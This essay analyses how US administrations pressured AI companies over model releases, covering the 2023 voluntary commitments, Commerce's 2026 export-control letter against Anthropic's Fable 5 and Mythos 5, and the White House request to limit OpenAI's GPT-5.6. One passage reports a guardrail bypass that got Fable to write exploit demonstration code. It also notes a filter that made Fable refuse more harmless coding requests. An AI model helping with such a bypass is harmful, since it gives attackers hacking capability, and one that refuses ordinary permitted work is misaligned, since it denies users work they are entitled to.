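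Much of what the companies promised was also familiar to them. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) observed that many AI companies already did red-teaming, and Thierer wrote in October that developers did it regularly. Some companies wanted more government involvement. Microsoft, for example, had pushed for a federal agency to regulate AI. As Just Security has said, industry often has its own reasons for signing up to voluntary regulation. A large company may welcome standards that it already meets and that smaller rivals would find expensive.

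Most critics at the time thought the pledges too weak. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The legal commentary on the FTC treated the pledges as enforceable, but noted that the companies had accepted only what they wanted to and that the text apparently contained nothing about training data. If officials were forcing concessions from these companies, they gained rather little in July 2023, so Thierer's worry makes more sense if it was about what would follow.

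### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues checked the pledges against what the 16 signatories had themselves published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers or included AI systems in its bug bounty programme. A company earned a point only if its published material documented that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

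The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13. The averages for each commitment varied about as widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
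| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent. The bottom score is uncertain because Palantir has full marks in the paper's table of results but is listed in the text among the companies with zero. This discrepancy accounts for the different figure in the abstract, 17 per cent.

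These numbers count against the strongest version of Thierer's claim, that frightened companies do whatever the president wants. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented sharing non-public information with the government, the promise officials could have used most directly. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but a company would do that anyway to sell them. However, a company that missed a point may still have kept its promise, because only the public-reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and a firm might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights.

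The scores are much weaker evidence of whether the White House coerced anyone. A company that already met 16 of the 30 indicators in June 2023, signed, and changed nothing would score 53 per cent, and so would a company that met none of them and adopted 16 practices because it feared the president. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what each company did before it signed, and preferably what its executives wrote to each other about signing.

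The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, and that group included most of the largest developers, so the gap may not reflect closer attention from the White House. Low scores do not rule out coercion either, since a nervous company might sign to please officials and then do as little as it could. The study does show that the White House built no means of checking compliance. Without monitoring, officials would find it hard to punish companies consistently for breaking vague promises, though they could still single out one company.

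### What the First Amendment forbids

Ferguson's distinction between suggestions and threats has a long history at the Supreme Court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors not to carry titles it considered objectionable. The Court held that officials violate the First Amendment when they use threats of legal sanctions and other coercion against a third party to suppress speech they dislike.

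The Court applied this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* on May 30, 2024. Maria Vullo had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo* (2024) describes the allegation that she began investigating insurers' dealings with the NRA, the gun-rights group, in 2017. After the Parkland school shooting in 2018, the NRA said, she pressed companies she regulated to cut ties with it. All nine justices agreed that, if this was true, she had coerced the companies in order to punish the NRA's advocacy. Justice Sotomayor compared the case to *Bantam Books* and wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", according to the Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and to pursue real violations of insurance law, as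 Deseret News (2024) reported. The ruling only let the lawsuit proceed, on facts the NRA still had to prove. The appeals court dismissed it again in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials for allegedly pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and other subjects. The Court held by six votes to three that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. Howe, in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, reports that Justice Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. The Supreme Court (2024) said the platforms had "independent incentives" to moderate content and often used their own judgement. Anyone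 who sues now has to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform. The three dissenters, led by Justice Alito, thought that at least one plaintiff had shown enough to have standing.

Thierer's opponents and allies both cite such cases when they discuss jawboning, but the cases would have done little to help a company that resented the White House commitments, because the constitutional rule concerns speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes trying to convince people from coercing them in order to punish or suppress what they say. *Vullo* would apply fairly directly if an official threatened an AI company because its chatbot criticised the president. But a company threatened for refusing to let a government laboratory test whether its model could break into computer networks would have to explain what opinion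 the official was trying to suppress. It would have a better argument about promises that concern a model's output, such as reducing bias, but most of the testing and security promises don't concern output.

*Murthy* would also make it harder for outsiders to sue. The writers and producers who sued over the family viewing hour were outsiders, since they were not the targets of Wiley's pressure. A start-up or a user who sued over the AI pledges would have to separate the government's influence from the company's own reasons for testing its models, and most of the companies had such reasons. A company that made the pledges could sue more easily, but it had already decided not to offend the government.

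Ferguson also ruled against the FCC under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that law applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not one. A company that thought Biden had exceeded his authority under the Defense Production Act could have challenged the reporting duty imposed in October 2023, but before then officials had only made requests, so there was no order to challenge.

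## Requests, orders and model releases under the Trump administration, 2025 and 2026

After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. He also rescinded a rule that had put model weights on the export control list (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). His administration promised to leave the industry alone, but by the end of June 2026 it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a third. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made one company at a time without clear rules.

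### The Pentagon dispute and Executive Order 14409

The first confrontation came in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a contract they were negotiating for AI on classified systems. The Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that the military considers a security danger, and the company fought the designation in court. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. During the Biden administration, Thierer had warned that the government could use its purchasing to pressure AI companies.

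In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and officials became more interested in seeing such models before the public did. The White House drafted an order setting up a voluntary review and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI "czar", had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would become de facto licensing, in which firms would need official approval to release a product even though no law required it.

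Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials would help choose. Because those partners might get a model before the public does, the public release could be delayed by more than 30 days.

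Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The clause offers limited protection, because the order leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws and gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. Just Security argued that the administration could not have created a licensing system without a statute anyway. The Commerce Department used such a statute ten days after the signing.

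### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

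Bullock (2026), who had read the order, reports in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that Commerce issued it as an "is informed" letter. Under the export control regulations, Commerce can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment. Commerce had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

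The letter was therefore a binding order, and ignoring it could have been illegal. But it lacked most of the safeguards of formal rulemaking, and Anthropic said it gave no specific details of the security concern. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

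Sacks defended the letter as a last resort. He said a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or pull the model. In his post in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), he describes Fable as Mythos with guardrails, so a failure of those guardrails would give the wrong people Mythos's hacking abilities.

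Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that no AI company can make a model completely resistant to such tricks. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also reported that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted Fable back on sale, though it said that Commerce's researchers also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the results are right, this bypass gave an attacker nothing new, but a variant could still have reached something worse, which was part of Sacks's worry. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also made Fable refuse harmless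 coding requests more often.

On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing. Still, Anthropic made them while trying to get a binding order lifted, which is much better evidence of pressure than anyone produced about the White House commitments of 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post, quoted in Enterprise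 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only about 20 companies. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked it to start with a small group, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No published order or rule required this. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI made the model generally available the next day.

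Several facts suggest that the Anthropic letter made this request harder for OpenAI to refuse. Fable was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the limits. Lutnick, whose department had sent the letter, discussed GPT-5.6 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, two days before the release. He wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was what happened to models that capable. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, and Altman called the limited launch "bad news" when he announced it.

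Sacks's account, if accurate, strengthens this inference. He said officials first made a request to Anthropic and turned to export controls when the company refused. Other developers could conclude that they might lose a model if they refused a request.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI would have cooperated anyway. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and, according to Axios's source, had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI said it accepted the limits because that was the best route to a broad release within weeks, though a firm that feared a longer delay would probably say the same. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar export controls on comparable models, but Altman could hardly have relied on those reports.

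The letter probably influenced the terms OpenAI accepted more than its willingness to talk to the government. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has published an internal document like the NBC note that recorded Wiley's "not very veiled threats". But Wiley was threatening rules that he doubted the FCC could adopt, while Commerce had just used its power against OpenAI's closest rival.

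### Thierer's response

Thierer criticised the administration within days. On June 14 he and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, published *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (Chilson and Thierer, 2026). They had little sympathy for Anthropic's politics and pointed out that it had just called on governments to block dangerous models, but they thought the intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". They wrote that every AI model will have flaws that need patching, and that companies will hold back new tools if officials keep using export controls without explanation. They also returned to Thierer's old image of the sword of Damocles, saying the government should not hang one over every lab "with no indication when it might drop or why" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, 2026).

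The next day Thierer told Politico, in an interview that appears in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that the government's vetting of models was "not voluntary at all". He said that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", and he worried about "politically unfavored actors" having to pull models late on a Friday. His suspicion had some basis, since Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded to the letter by writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

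Thierer made much the same complaint about Trump, who shared his dislike of AI regulation, as he had about Biden. He also had better evidence this time. In 2023 he could name no company that had acted against its own judgement, but now Anthropic had publicly disputed the order it was obeying and OpenAI had said that the process should not become the norm. Thierer had described Biden's reporting duty as "guilty until proven innocent", but the phrase better describes requiring a licence before foreigners can use a model.

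Thierer's clearest example, though, was a formal order, so the main objection to it is that officials acted without published standards or reasons. The order is also a problem for his 2024 proposal to rely on agencies' existing powers, such as product recalls. Commerce used an existing power, from a 2018 statute, and Anthropic compared the result to a recall. Thierer could answer that a proper recall depends on a published safety standard and a demonstrated defect. But then he would need Congress both to limit how agencies use their existing powers and to deny them new ones.

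### "De facto licensing" from two directions

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, reached a similar diagnosis in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release. He had argued when Trump signed the order that it really created an involuntary system of preapproval, and he thought events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approved, including the administration, which he believed did not know what safeguards would satisfy it for a model as capable as Mythos.

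At the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner called the export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". His fears differed from Thierer's: he wrote that without published rules, the administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. Conner conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wanted Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Thierer would probably consider even that too close to licensing.

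"De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 episode fairly well, since OpenAI waited for a clearance that no law required. It describes Fable less well, because Commerce had imposed an actual licence requirement. Google said on July 21 that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release (Fortune, 2026), which does not in itself amount to waiting for permission.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

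The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework had met its deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day, and that those present agreed to it.

Sources described parts of it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would take part, which would make it harder to say who is responsible for a delay.

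A company that was not at the meeting cannot tell whether its next model is covered. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition wanted the framework's text published. Later that month the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that had sued for the policy. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Classifying a test of hacking ability is reasonable, because publishing it could help attackers or let developers train for it, but those reasons hardly apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps of a review.

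Legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had defended a written process in May, when Trump called off the first signing. They accepted that voluntary review delays models, can become a template for a mandatory scheme, and lets officials favour some companies when choosing trusted partners. But they argued that dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still get access through private channels, on terms they set case by case. Ball had called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein also argued that a White House with no settled procedure would be likely to overreact to a serious AI-enabled cyberattack.

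Events in June supported much of this. The order was in force, but the framework was not due until August, and meanwhile officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI one at a time. Both companies asked for a regular process. But a finished framework would not have stopped the letter to Anthropic, because Commerce acted under a separate law. An unpublished framework also does not provide the public, contestable regulation that Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted. It may help the companies that have read it to plan, but their smaller competitors still have to guess what it says.

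### A court ruling and two bills

In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic and against Hegseth and his department. Calvert (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* that the decision illustrated the harm officials do when they make flimsy claims of a security threat and attack companies on social media. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that legal tensions with the Pentagon were still continuing in September, even as Anthropic offered other agencies a newer version of the model that Commerce had restricted in June. Unlike OpenAI, which had received only a request and complied with it, Anthropic had a formal action to contest.

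Spence Purnell's *Common Ground on Censorship* (R Street Institute, 2026) describes two bills in Congress meant to help the targets of informal pressure. The JAWBONE Act, from Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, would allow lawsuits against federal agencies and officials who coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, online service or AI provider into acting against protected speech. Plaintiffs would not have to show that the coercion worked, which would ease the problem of proof that has defeated many such cases, including *Murthy*. The bill would also create a public portal recording officials' communications with companies and have inspectors general carry out audits. It exempts legitimate law enforcement and rules out punitive damages.

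Representative Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which targets federal employees who try to censor AI. Purnell says it too would give Americans a way to push back. Both bills were newly introduced when he wrote on June 24.

Officials asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because of the model's hacking ability. The JAWBONE Act, like the ruling in *Vullo*, concerns speech, so it would probably do little for a company in OpenAI's position. The portal might be more useful if it covered such contacts, because it could show what officials asked for and what they said would happen if the company refused. Conner's proposal fits the events of June more closely, since it would require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal authority it uses.
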